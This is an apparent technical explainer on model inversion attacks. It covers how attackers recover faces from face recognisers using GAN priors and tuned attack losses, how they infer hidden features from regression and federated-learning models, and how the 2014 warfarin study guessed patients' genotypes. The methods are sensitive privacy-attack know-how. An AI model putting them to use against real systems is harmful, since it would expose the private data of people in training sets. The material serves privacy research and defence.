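# Model inversion attacks on regression and generative models: how the attack's loss function is changed

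## What a model inversion attack optimises

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model to recover information about its inputs, often private training data. The attacker chooses an output, such as the label for one person in a face-recognition system, and searches for an input that makes the model produce it. If the search succeeds, the result is a face that looks like that person, even though the attacker started without a photograph. The first attack of this name, in 2014, was on a regression model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, but most studies since then have attacked classifiers, according to *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 130 papers. The standard objective comes from the work on classifiers.

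### What the attacker has to work with

A classifier takes an input x, say a photograph, and returns one number for each class. In a neural network the last layer produces raw numbers, the logits o_1, …, o_K, for K classes. A function called softmax turns them into scores:

p_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

The scores are positive and add up to 1, so people usually read them as probabilities. A face recogniser for 1,000 people has 1,000 classes, and p_c is its score for person c. The model under attack is called the target model, and the output the attacker wants it to reproduce is the target output, which here is a class.

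How the attacker searches depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which gives how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. Most attacks follow the gradient in small steps. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If those include scores, the attacker can rank candidate images and generate new ones from the best, as in a genetic algorithm. For models that return only the winning label, the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. The attacker can probe nearby images and note where the label changes, or train a substitute model on the target model's labels and compute gradients through the substitute, as in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023).

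### From Bayes' rule to an attack loss

Given a target output y, which input x most probably produced it? Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

Since p(y) does not depend on x, it drops out of the search. Taking logarithms, the most probable input is the one that maximises

log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Flipping the signs turns this into something to minimise, the attack loss:

attack loss(x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(x)

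The first term measures misfit and is large when the model's output on x is far from the target output. The second term is large when x is implausible as an input, regardless of the model's output. It represents the prior, which is the attacker's knowledge of what inputs normally look like. Zhou and colleagues write the general form as L(f(x), y) + λR(x), where f is the target model, L is any measure of discrepancy between outputs, R is any penalty on implausible inputs and λ is a weight. In the derivation λ is 1, but in practice attackers choose it because neither term is an exact log-probability.

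For a classifier, the misfit is cross-entropy. If the target class c is written as a vector t with a 1 in position c and 0 everywhere else, the cross-entropy between t and the scores is −Σ_i t_i log p_i. Every term except the one for i = c is zero, so the sum equals −log p_c, which is −log p(y | x) when y is class c.

Cross-entropy is also the usual loss for training classifiers, so the two uses are easy to confuse. During training, the developer changes the weights to reduce the training loss on a fixed set of photographs, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the photograph to reduce the attack loss. The two losses can have the same formula, but several of the stronger attacks use a different one.

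Most attacks look for a single best x. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (2022) instead fits a distribution to the posterior p(x | y), which yields more varied reconstructions.

### Why searching over pixels fails

The most direct way to minimise the attack loss is to start from a blank or random image and adjust its pixels. A 2015 attack did this with hand-designed smoothing as its prior and recovered blurry greyscale faces from shallow networks, but the method fails on deep networks.

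Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, measured how badly pixel search performs. They trained three face recognisers on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities and tried to reconstruct the people. They then trained a separate classifier to recognise the same 1,000 people, and defined attack accuracy as the share of reconstructions that this classifier assigned to the right person. Pixel search scored 0% on all three networks. The target models still put its meaningless patterns in the intended class, so the attack had succeeded as measured by its own loss.

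These patterns are adversarial examples, inputs that get a confident classification without resembling anything in the class. They are unsurprising because training constrains a face recogniser's scores on faces but does little to constrain them on other images, and an unrestricted search mostly tries other images. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and almost every setting of them looks like noise.

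*The Secret Revealer* addressed this problem with a learned prior. The attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public face photographs, none of which show the people in the private data. The GAN's generator G turns a short random vector z into an image, and its discriminator D learns to tell generated images from real ones. The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels, so every candidate x = G(z) is at least roughly a face. The attack loss becomes a weighted sum of −log p_c, computed on G(z), and −D(G(z)), which penalises images that the discriminator scores as unrealistic.

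Against the strongest of the three recognisers, this reached 46% attack accuracy, and the right person was among the evaluation classifier's top five predictions in 76% of cases. As a control, Zhang and colleagues used the prior alone, generating faces from the public data without using the target model. Those faces looked realistic but scored 0%. Since the misfit alone had given noise that the target model classified as the right person, the attack needed both the misfit and the prior to recover that person's face.

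Later attacks mostly kept the generator and dropped the discriminator term. The discriminator learned from public photographs, so it pulls the search towards the public data and away from the private data, which may look different. Without it, log p(x) is reduced to a hard restriction of the search to images that the generator can produce.

### The loss matters even for classifiers

By 2022 the standard recipe had a public dataset, a generator and a cross-entropy misfit. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, argued that the cross-entropy was holding it back. The reason lies in its gradient. In terms of the logits,

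−log p_c = −o_c + log Σ_j exp(o_j)

and the derivative with respect to o_i is p_i − t_i, the score minus the target. At a target-class score of 0.5 the entry for that class is −0.5. At 0.99 it is −0.01, and the entries for all the other classes together add up to only 0.01. The gradient that moves z is this vector multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to z, so it tends to fade as the score approaches 1.

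It is useful in training for corrections to shrink as the score rises, because the model needs little correction on a photograph it already classifies correctly. This is a problem in an attack, where an image can score highly long before it shows the right face. Struppek and colleagues found that most visible change happens while the score is still low. After that the search stalls, and features from the random starting vector, such as the wrong hair or age, stay in the picture.

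Their replacement was a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is the target vector t with its 1 lowered very slightly, because at exactly 1 the denominator would be zero. Using normalised logits instead of softmax scores makes a large difference. Suppose there are 530 classes, the target class has a logit of 20 and every other class has a logit of 1. Softmax gives the target class a score of about 0.999997, so the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero. But the target class's entry in u is only 20/549, or about 0.04, so u is still far from v and the Poincaré loss can still fall substantially.

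The attack uses a StyleGAN2 generator that other researchers had trained on public portraits. The attacker picks starting vectors by score, optimises them while randomly cropping the images, and keeps the results that score best under further random transformations. Against a model that recognises 530 actors and actresses, top-1 attack accuracy was 93.95% with the Poincaré loss and 76.02% with cross-entropy, with everything else unchanged. The only change in that ablation that lowered accuracy more was using a weaker generator, which gave 57.66%. Restoring the discriminator term gave 79.43%.

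Other groups addressed the same weakness more simply. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a max-margin loss, −o_c + max_{j≠c} o_j, which is the highest non-target logit minus the target logit. Its derivative is −1 with respect to the target logit and +1 with respect to the highest non-target logit, however large the target logit becomes, so the gradient cannot vanish at the logits. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) later used the k highest non-target logits instead of only the highest.

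*Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) criticises cross-entropy because it can fall either when the target logit rises or when the other logits fall. The paper argues that only a rising target logit reliably brings the image closer to the person's training photographs. Its logit-maximisation loss is therefore −o_c, the negative of the target logit, plus a penalty that keeps the activations in the network's second-to-last layer near typical values for public images. Without the penalty, the search could raise the logit simply by inflating all the activations. In the paper's experiments, substituting this loss raised the accuracy of the 2019 attack from 30.60% to 78.53%, and that of a stronger successor from 80.53% to 92.47%.

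Yuan and colleagues consider distance from rival classes an advantage of the max-margin loss, whereas Nguyen and colleagues consider it a distraction. In *MIBench*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested all four losses in the Plug & Play attack against one recogniser. They then repeated the test with model augmentation, a technique from Nguyen and colleagues in which the attacker trains three models to imitate the target model on public images and computes the attack loss on them as well as on the target.

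| Attack loss | Quantity to minimise | Attack accuracy, target model alone | Attack accuracy, with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_c | 76.9% | 94.6% |
| Max-margin | strongest rival logit − o_c | 81.2% | 91.8% |
| Logit maximisation | −o_c | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| Poincaré | d(u, v) | 91.3% | 90.1% |

When the attack uses only the target model, the ranking supports the case against cross-entropy, and the gap between cross-entropy and Poincaré loss is close to the one in *Plug & Play Attacks*. Adding the copies mostly reverses the ranking. Model augmentation was meant to solve a different problem, reconstructions that exploit quirks of one network. Nguyen and colleagues found that 26.7% of reconstructions in their tests had a low loss on the target model and a high loss on another network trained for the same task. Model augmentation may also help with vanishing gradients,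 if the imperfect copies still supply a gradient after the target model has saturated. No loss is best in general, and the choice matters a great deal in some attacks and hardly at all in others. A comparison is only informative if the rest of the attack stays fixed.

### What the attack recovers, and what it does not

Several other privacy attacks resemble model inversion. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. In gradient inversion, the attacker sees the weight updates that participants share during collaborative training and looks for inputs that would have caused them.

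Attribute inference is closer to model inversion. The attacker knows most of a person's features and searches for a missing one, using the same objective but holding the known part of x fixed. Partial knowledge helps a lot. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker photographs with the centre of the face masked out, attack accuracy was 78% to 82%, compared with 28% to 46% from scratch. Some of that accuracy came from the visible pixels, since filling in the masked area without using the target model scored 34%.

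A representative reconstruction is an input typical of a class, while a record reconstruction is one particular training example. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists single samples, classes and distributions as possible targets of inversion, but the classifier attacks described so far aim for representative reconstructions. Struppek and colleagues say they do not try to recreate the training photographs, and their generator probably could not do so, since it produces whole heads with backgrounds while the training images were tight crops. This may do little to protect the people pictured, because a good likeness of a face identifies someone as surely as the original photograph would.

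The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction about which models are vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the more a model's predictions depend on the sensitive features, the closer an attacker can get to the true distribution of those features for a given class. Earlier researchers had concluded that overfitted models, which predict less well on new data, are the ones at risk, but they were considering the features of individuals in a specific training set rather than what is typical of a class.

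### Five assumptions

Model inversion works well on classifiers because five conditions all hold. These are easy to overlook when the target output is a class, but any of them can fail when it is a number, a sentence or an image.

1. The attacker knows a target output. With a classifier this costs nothing. The classes form a finite list, and the attacker can work through it by index without knowing whose face belongs to which number.

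2. The target output singles out a person or a record. In face recognition one class is one person. That is a fact about the task, and it does not hold for classifiers in general. Zhang and colleagues also inverted a chest X-ray classifier with seven disease classes and reached 71% attack accuracy, but an X-ray typical of a disease does not point to any patient.

3. The model gives a usable search signal. Small changes to the input have to change the output in a way that the attacker can follow, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) identifies this sensitivity as the thing that makes black-box inversion possible. It can disappear. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports palm-recognition models, compressed to 8-bit integers, that gave the max-margin attack of Yuan and colleagues no effective gradient. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently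 Wrong*, took an ordinary face recogniser and rescaled its logits so that its scores became more extreme. Every predicted label stayed the same, yet the accuracy of the Plug & Play attack fell from 90% to 56%. Rescaling all the logits by one factor cancels out in the Poincaré loss, so the damage probably came through the steps where the attacker picks starting points and final images by score.

4. A good prior exists. Public photographs of faces are plentiful, but they have to resemble the private ones. When Qiu and colleagues replaced a generator trained on portrait photographs with one trained on faces from artworks, the Plug & Play attack on a celebrity recogniser dropped from 93.6% to 46.3%, and the attack by Yuan and colleagues from 95.3% to 12.6%. A newer attack that also adjusts the generator's intermediate layers lost only about five points, so a poor prior is not always fatal.

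5. Someone can check success. Researchers do it with an evaluation classifier, which they can train because they hold the private data. A real attacker has no such thing, and the attack loss is a poor substitute: Struppek and colleagues show three reconstructions of one person that all score close to 1.0 on the target model and share none of the person's characteristic features. Under random cropping and resizing the scores of those three fell to nearly zero, so an attacker can weed out some failures without the private data. Leaving out that final selection lowered attack accuracy from 93.95% to 80.46%. Even this check relies on there being a class whose score can hold steady or collapse.

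## Replacing the class score with a numerical target

A regression model returns a number, such as a drug dose, a house price or a person's age. It has no class score to maximize, so the attacker picks a target number and searches for inputs that make the model return it. To learn about a particular patient from a model that predicts drug doses, the attacker needs that patient's dose, for example from a prescription.

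The attack loss is still the sum of a misfit term, −log p(y | x), and a prior term, −log p(x). Only the misfit term needs a new formula.

### From an error distribution to an attack loss

A classifier's score serves as p(y | x). Most regression models supply only a single prediction f(x), so the attacker has to assume how far from it the target output might lie:

y = f(x) + ε

In the model y = f(x) + ε, ε is an error with an assumed distribution. The probability density of y given x is the density of ε at y − f(x), and the misfit is the negative logarithm of that density. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018), a textbook on recovering unknown quantities from indirect measurements, derives its loss functions this way.

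If the errors are Gaussian with variance σ², their density is proportional to exp(−(y − f(x))²/(2σ²)), and the misfit is squared error divided by 2σ². If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the density is proportional to exp(−|y − f(x)|/b), and the misfit is absolute error divided by b. When there are several target outputs, one badly wrong value affects the result less with absolute error than with squared error.

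Some models predict a quantile instead of an average. A model of the 0.9 quantile, for instance, returns a level that the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten. Developers train such models with the pinball loss, which is absolute error with different weights on the two sides, as *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) explains. For the quantile level τ and u = y − f(x), it is

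ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)u if u < 0

Minimising the pinball loss is the same as maximising the likelihood under an asymmetric Laplace error distribution. *Robust Interpolated Quantile Estimators* (2026) gives its density as τ(1 − τ)/b · exp(−ρ_τ(u)/b). At τ = 0.9, an outcome one unit above the prediction adds nine times as much to the loss as an outcome one unit below it. This asymmetry is reasonable if the attacker knows the person's actual outcome. If the attacker knows the quantile that the model returned, the asymmetry serves no purpose, and squared or absolute error is a better choice.

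For several outputs with correlated Gaussian errors, the misfit is half the squared distance weighted by the inverse of the error covariance matrix Γ. Suppose a model predicts two blood-pressure readings whose errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If a candidate input's predictions are both one unit too high, the misfit is 0.53. If one is a unit too high and the other a unit too low, the misfit is 10, although the ordinary squared distance is the same. The second pattern is very improbable because the errors usually rise and fall together.

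| Assumed errors | Misfit | Gradient with respect to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | (y − f(x))² / 2σ² | (f(x) − y) / σ² |
| Laplace | \|y − f(x)\| / b | −1/b below the target, +1/b above it |
| Asymmetric Laplace | ρ_τ(y − f(x)) / b | −τ/b below the target, (1 − τ)/b above it |
| Correlated Gaussian | ½ (y − f(x))ᵀ Γ⁻¹ (y − f(x)) | Γ⁻¹ (f(x) − y) |

The error can be real, as in the 2014 warfarin attack, where the attacker knew the dose doctors had settled on for a patient and the model's prediction only approximated it. Rounding and deliberately added noise also cause error. But if the attacker has the model's exact output, ε is zero, and without a prior every loss in the table has the same minimisers, which are all the inputs for which f(x) = y. The choice of loss then affects only how the search reaches them.

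### Overshooting the target

With σ² = 1, the gradient of the squared-error misfit is f(x) − y, the prediction minus the target, which has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient. But a softmax score never quite reaches 1, so an attacker can keep lowering the loss by raising the target logit. A regression prediction can reach its target exactly, and if it overshoots, the gradient changes sign and pushes it back.

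This rules out most of the improved losses for classifiers. Logit maximisation, −o_c, would become −f(x), and minimising that finds the patient with the highest dose the model can produce rather than a patient on 5 mg. The max-margin loss needs a rival class and the Poincaré loss needs a target vector with a single 1, neither of which exists in regression. Vanishing gradients are also less of a problem here. The squared-error gradient shrinks near its target, but by then the prediction is correct and the target output contains no further information about the input.

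The gradients of absolute error and pinball loss stay the same size as the prediction approaches the target and change sign once it passes, so a search with a fixed step size tends to jump back and forth across the target.

To move the input, the attacker multiplies the gradient in the table by the gradient of the model itself. For squared error this gives

(f(x) − y) ∇f(x)

The target output affects only the factor in brackets, a single number that determines how far the search moves along ∇f(x) and whether it moves forwards or backwards. The direction of ∇f(x) comes from the model alone. In a linear model, ∇f(x) is the same everywhere, so the search can only move along one straight line.

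### A worked example

For example, an attack might target an output of 5 from the two-feature model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂. Both features are standardised, so 0 is average and most people's values lie between −2 and 2.

The model outputs exactly 5 for the inputs (2, 1), (3, −1) and (0, 5), and for every other point on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 5. This line is the level set, the set of all inputs that give the same output. Without a prior, the attack loss reaches zero at a point that depends on where the search starts. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at (2, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), ends at (2.6, −0.2) if it starts from (3, 0), and does not move if it starts from (0, 5).

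Now add a standard normal prior on each feature. Leaving out constants, the attack loss is

(5 − 2x₁ − x₂)² / (2σ²) + (x₁² + x₂²) / 2

Write r for the remaining error, 5 − 2x₁ − x₂. Setting both derivatives to zero gives x₁ = 2r/σ² and x₂ = r/σ², so x₁ is always twice x₂. Substituting x₁ = 2x₂ into r and solving gives

x₂ = 5 / (5 + σ²), x₁ = 10 / (5 + σ²)

With a noise variance of 1, the best estimate is (1.67, 0.83), for which the model predicts 4.17. This prediction falls short of 5 because the prior pulls both features towards zero. As the noise variance goes to zero, the estimate tends to (2, 1), the point on the line closest to the average person. With absolute error (Laplace errors of variance 1), the best estimate is already exactly (2, 1), because the gradient of the misfit does not weaken near the target and the prior never overcomes it.

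In this example, the weight λ in the general attack loss is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If the prior has variance s² instead of 1, multiplying the loss by σ² gives λ = σ²/s².

The estimate is the centre of a distribution, but the distribution's spread matters more for privacy. Before the attack, the variance is 1 in every direction. Afterwards, the variance in the direction (2, 1) is σ²/(σ² + 5), which is 1/6 for a noise variance of 1 and approaches zero as the noise disappears. The variance along the level set, in the direction (1, −2), is still 1 whatever the noise. So even a noiseless measurement leaves the attacker as uncertain about x₁ − 2x₂ as they were before they had the model.

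The prior determines the estimate along that missing direction. If the attacker believes that the average person has features (0, 3) instead of (0, 0), the best estimate moves from (2, 1) to (0.8, 3.4), with the same model, the same target output and no noise. Both estimates fit the target perfectly, so the model's output can't be used to choose between them.

*Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* proves the general result for linear models with Gaussian priors and errors. If a model has d features and k independent outputs, with d > k, then as the noise approaches zero, the uncertainty disappears in k directions and remains in the other d − k. The prior affects the answer only in those remaining directions. For a model with 100 features and one output, the attacker depends entirely on the prior in 99 directions.

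The main difference from face recognition, where each class is one person, is that many people can share a predicted dose. A low attack loss therefore does not identify any of them. If the real patient is at (3, −1), the reconstruction (2, 1) has zero misfit but puts the patient's second feature on the wrong side of average.

A single best estimate can also be unlike any real person. According to the textbook, a vector of 1,000 independent standard normal features nearly always has a length between about 30 and 33. An attacker who inverts one linear output of a model with these features gets an estimate that is exactly average in 999 directions, which is true of hardly any real person.

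In nonlinear models the level set may curve or break into pieces. If f(x) = x₁² + x₂², the level set is a circle, and under a prior that treats all directions alike, every point on it is equally probable. The average of these points is the circle's centre, which gives the wrong output. In *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020) studied the function sin(3πx₁) + cos(3πx₂), whose level set for a target of −0.3 is several separate rings. They warn that a network trained with squared error to map outputs directly to inputs tends to return an average of the valid answers, which is usually not valid itself.

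### What narrows the level set

A second output can let the attacker recover the features without a prior. Suppose the model in the example also returns x₁ − x₂, and its value for the patient is 4. The two equations have one solution, (3, −1). But the outputs have to carry different information. A second output of 4x₁ + 2x₂ would add nothing, and one of 2.1x₁ + x₂ would add little in practice, because a small error in either output value would cause a large error in the recovered features.

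*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) shows how an attack can use several outputs. In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different features of the same people run a joint model without showing each other their data. The attack targets a logistic-regression classifier, but it solves equations just as one would for regression. The logarithm of the ratio of two class scores is a linear function of the features, so c classes give c − 1 linear equations. If the equations are independent and there are at most c − 1 unknown features, the solution is exact.

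In the paper's illustration, a bank knows a customer's age and income, and a financial-technology company holds two more figures, 8,000 and 3. The bank uses three class scores and the model's weights to estimate these figures as 8,011.8 and 3.046. The error comes from rounding.

Known features help the attacker by reducing the number of unknowns. In the two-feature example, an attacker who knows that x₂ is −1 can solve for x₁ and get 3. A single numerical output is most dangerous in this kind of attack, which is called attribute inference.

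Known feature ranges can also help the attacker. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and keep only the part of the level set inside those limits. They guess the centre of the smallest ball that contains this part, which minimises the worst possible error. The limits help more when the target is extreme, so people with extreme predictions have less protection than people with ordinary ones. For example, if 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, x₁ can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 and x₂ anywhere from 0 to 1. If the sum is 2.8, close to its maximum of 3, x₁ must be at least 0.9 and x₂ at least 0.8.

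Repeated queries often add little information about the unknown features. A deterministic model returns the same number each time it is queried about the same person. If the model adds fresh noise to each answer, averaging n answers divides the noise variance by n, but in the worked example this only sharpens the estimate along the direction (2, 1), which was not the main problem. Changing the known features between queries does not help with a linear model, because the unknown features contribute the same amount every time. It can help when the known and unknown features interact, because each query then gives a new equation.

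An attacker can learn more from predictions about many different people. Rassouli and colleagues prove that if the other organisation holds only one feature, an attacker who knows just the signs of the model's parameters can reconstruct that feature perfectly, given enough predictions. For neural networks, *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* proposes training a generator on accumulated predictions. The generator takes the known features and random numbers, and guesses the unknown features. The attacker adjusts it until the target model's predictions for the completed records match the accumulated ones. The attacker thus learns how the known and unknown features are related, which a prior would otherwise have to provide, though this does not shrink any one person's level set.

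### What makes a model invertible

In the worked example, the feature with the larger coefficient leaks more. With no noise, the variance of x₁ falls from 1 to 0.2, while that of x₂ falls only to 0.8. *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this kind of leakage.

They define an attack as a guessing game with two versions. In both, a record is drawn at random from the training data, and the attacker guesses a sensitive value in it from partial information. The attacker can also query the model in only one version. The attack's advantage is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. Subtracting this baseline avoids blaming the model for correct guesses that an attacker with a good prior might make without it. For warfarin, the attacker in both versions guesses a patient's genetic marker from the patient's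 other features and the general statistics of the training data. In the version with the model, the attacker also has the patient's dose.

Their exact results are for models with n yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, where all combinations of features are equally likely. The key quantity is the influence of a feature, which is the probability that flipping it changes the output:

Inf_i(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with feature i flipped) ]

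Suppose the attacker knows the output and every feature except i. They can run the model with both possible values of feature i. If the two outputs differ, the true output reveals the right value. If they are the same, the attacker has to guess and is right half the time. The success rate is therefore

Inf_i + (1 − Inf_i)/2 = 1/2 + Inf_i/2

Without the model, the attacker's probability of guessing correctly would be 1/2, so the advantage is Inf_i/2. Wu and colleagues prove that no attack can do better. How the developer trained the model doesn't matter, since the influence depends only on the finished function.

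The most invertible model is parity, whose output depends on whether the number of "yes" features is odd or even. Flipping any feature changes the output, so the attacker always succeeds. Among models in which every feature matters, the least invertible give one output for a single combination of features and the other output for all the rest. Each feature's influence is 2^(1−n), or about 0.002 for ten features. That figure is an average, however, and for a person with the rare combination, the output reveals every feature, much as a prediction near the maximum does in a linear model.

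Suppose the attacker's information is noisy, so that each known feature is correct with probability 1/2 + ρ/2. For parity, the influence falls from 1 to ρ^(n−1), because a single wrong feature flips the attacker's answer. With 20 features, and each known one correct 95% of the time, the success rate drops from 100% to about 57%. Wu and colleagues call this effect "invertibility interference". Under noise, their simple attack is no longer optimal for every model, so the formula does not give a general upper limit on leakage.

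Errors in the known features hurt the attacker less in linear regression than in parity. The coefficient w_i is the counterpart of influence. If the attacker knows every other feature and the exact output, any non-zero coefficient is enough to solve for feature i. An error of ε in the output becomes an error of ε/w_i in the inferred feature, and an error in a known feature j is multiplied by w_j/w_i. With 20 equal coefficients and independent errors of the same size in the 19 known features, the error in the inferred feature is √19, or about 4.4, times as large as the error in each known one. This error grows with the square root of the number of features, whereas the attacker's advantage against parity shrinks exponentially.

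Wu and colleagues also consider attackers who can see the values passed between a model's layers, which act as extra outputs. The researchers construct models in which seeing a single one-bit value lets the attacker compute any chosen yes-or-no function of the inputs, though the number of layers grows exponentially with the number of features.

They acknowledge that the framework sets no threshold for how large an advantage must be to count as a privacy breach, and that it covers only one organisation's model. Somebody else could collect similar data, train a similar model and draw the same conclusions about the same people.

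### The same search without an attacker

Engineers use the regression attack's loss function for design. They train a network to imitate a physical system, then adjust the inputs until the network predicts the behaviour they want. *Neural Networks for Inverse Design of Cascaded-Mode Near-Field Landscapes* (2026) does this in optics, starting from random design parameters and using the gradient to reduce the squared error between the predicted and desired fields.

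Ren and colleagues tested a general version of the method and found that it needs a prior for the same reason that attacks on face recognisers do. Without one, the search often left the region covered by the training data and found inputs for which the network wrongly predicted the target. They therefore added a penalty that is zero within the range of the training data and grows outside it. To measure error, they ran 200 candidate solutions through the real simulator and took the best. On a ballistics problem with four inputs and one output, the penalty reduced this error from 4.78 to 0.0000035. On a robot-arm problem, the error was already tiny without the penalty, so the need for a prior depends on how the network behaves outside its training data.

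The search performs well in these results, but engineers have an easier task than attackers because they can use any design in the level set, while an attacker wants the input that belongs to a particular person.

Data-free distillation is closer to the classifier attacks. It trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher" when the original training data is unavailable. The developer inverts the teacher to produce synthetic inputs and trains the student on the teacher's outputs for them. The student's accuracy shows how useful the synthetic inputs are, although they need not resemble any individual record.

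The best-known method for classifiers is DeepInversion, by Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*. It starts from random noise and minimises a loss with four parts:

- cross-entropy between the teacher's scores and an arbitrarily chosen class
- a penalty on images that are not smooth or have extreme pixel values
- a penalty on internal activations whose means and variances differ from those of the training data, which many networks store in their batch-normalisation layers
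- in an extended version, a term that rewards images on which the teacher's and student's class scores disagree

Only the cross-entropy and the disagreement term use class outputs. The smoothness and activation penalties would work unchanged for a regression network, and they account for most of the improvement. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the student reached 13.6% accuracy with cross-entropy alone, 30.0% after adding the smoothness penalty, and 91.4% after also adding the activation penalty. The disagreement term raised accuracy to 93.3%, compared with 95.4% for the teacher.

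*Synthetic data generation method for data-free knowledge distillation in regression neural networks* (Zhou and Chiam, 2023) replaces the class-based disagreement with the squared difference between the teacher's and student's predictions. The method draws random inputs from a Gaussian distribution and adjusts them slightly to increase this difference, with penalties on extreme inputs and predictions. A 2021 method trained a generator for the same purpose.

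The method beat random inputs on at least six of seven tables of numerical data, depending on the size of the student, but often only slightly. The biggest gain was on a CT-scan dataset, where the error was 0.198 with random inputs, 0.132 with the method and 0.103 for the teacher. Random Gaussian inputs are a reasonable prior for standardised tables but a very poor one for photographs.

For some tasks, Zhou and Chiam also restore a counterpart to the chosen class by drawing a random target number and penalising the squared distance between it and the teacher's prediction. This penalty is the squared-error attack loss. One of these tasks was predicting protein solubility from amino-acid content. The teacher in that task provided no gradients, so the search used an evolutionary algorithm. The student's error was 0.267, compared with 0.287 for random inputs and 0.250 for the teacher.

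The results were much worse for images. Zhou and Chiam trained a teacher to read handwritten digits as numbers, so that a picture of a 3 should give 3.0. The teacher's average error was 0.157. Students trained on the synthetic images had an average error of 1.179, and those trained with the generator method had an average error of 2.422, barely better than always answering 4.5. The method was also not entirely data-free, because the random starting images used the mean and variance of each pixel in the real dataset. The digit network had no batch-normalisation layers, and therefore no stored activation statistics to match, so the comparison with DeepInversion does not isolate the effect of using numbers instead of classes.

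## Inferring a hidden attribute from a regression model

In attribute inference, where only one of a person's features is unknown, the attacker can run the model with each possible value of that feature and pick the one whose prediction is closest to the known output. This requires no gradients or image generator. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used this method to infer patients' genes from a warfarin-dosing model.

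### The warfarin attack

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too low a dose can lead to a stroke, and too high a dose to uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of blood tests. To bring the starting dose closer to the right one, researchers train models on patients whose stable dose is known. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for much of the difference in dose between patients, so the models use a patient's genotype as well as age, height, weight, race and other medication.

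Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a linear regression model of this kind. They trained it on data from 2,644 patients from an international research consortium and set aside another 853 patients for validation. The consortium's data is public, but it resembles medical datasets that hospitals keep private while publishing the models trained on them.

The attacker in the study has:

- the model, which they can query with any input
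- the patient's stable dose
- either the patient's age, race, height and weight, or every feature except the genotype
- the frequency of each feature value in the dataset
- the typical size of the model's error, which researchers often publish with a regression model

The attacker lists every complete record x that agrees with the known features and gives each one a weight:

weight(x) = p(y − f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) ⋯ p_d(x_d)

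The attacker gives each candidate record x a weight, which is a product of several factors. The first factor is the probability density of the error the model would have made if x were the patient's true record and y the true dose. The other factors are the frequencies of the feature values in x. The attacker then adds up the weights of all candidate records with the same genotype and guesses the genotype with the largest total.

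With Gaussian errors, the negative logarithm of the weight is, up to a constant, (y − f(x))²/2σ² − Σ log p_i(x_i), which is the squared-error attack loss plus a prior term. The attacker adds up the weights to average over the unknown features they are not trying to infer, rather than looking for the single record with the lowest loss.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a patient takes 33 mg a week, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg, and the attacker knows everything except the patient's VKORC1 genotype.

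| Genotype | Predicted dose | Fit, exp(−error²/200) | Frequency | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 50 mg | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 13% |
| A/G | 40 mg | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 42% |
| A/A | 30 mg | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 45% |

The attacker guesses A/A by a narrow margin. If the frequencies were 0.20 for A/A and 0.44 for A/G, the attacker would guess A/G instead, even though A/A would still fit the dose better.

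Multiplying the frequencies treats the features as independent, which is false for real patients, since tall people tend to weigh more and genotype frequencies vary with ancestry. Fredrikson and colleagues chose this prior because it assumes nothing beyond the published frequencies. They show that no other method has a lower expected error rate if the prior is correct. They also warn that the attack may perform poorly when the separate frequencies are a poor guide to how features occur together.

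### How accurate the guesses were

Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is right for 36% of patients. The attack improved on this by up to 22 percentage points, reaching about 58%. A separate model trained on the patient records only to predict genotype was about 5 points more accurate than the attack.

For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the purpose-built predictor beat always guessing the most common genotype, which is right 75% of the time. Comparing an accuracy of 75% with one of 58% can therefore be misleading without the baselines.

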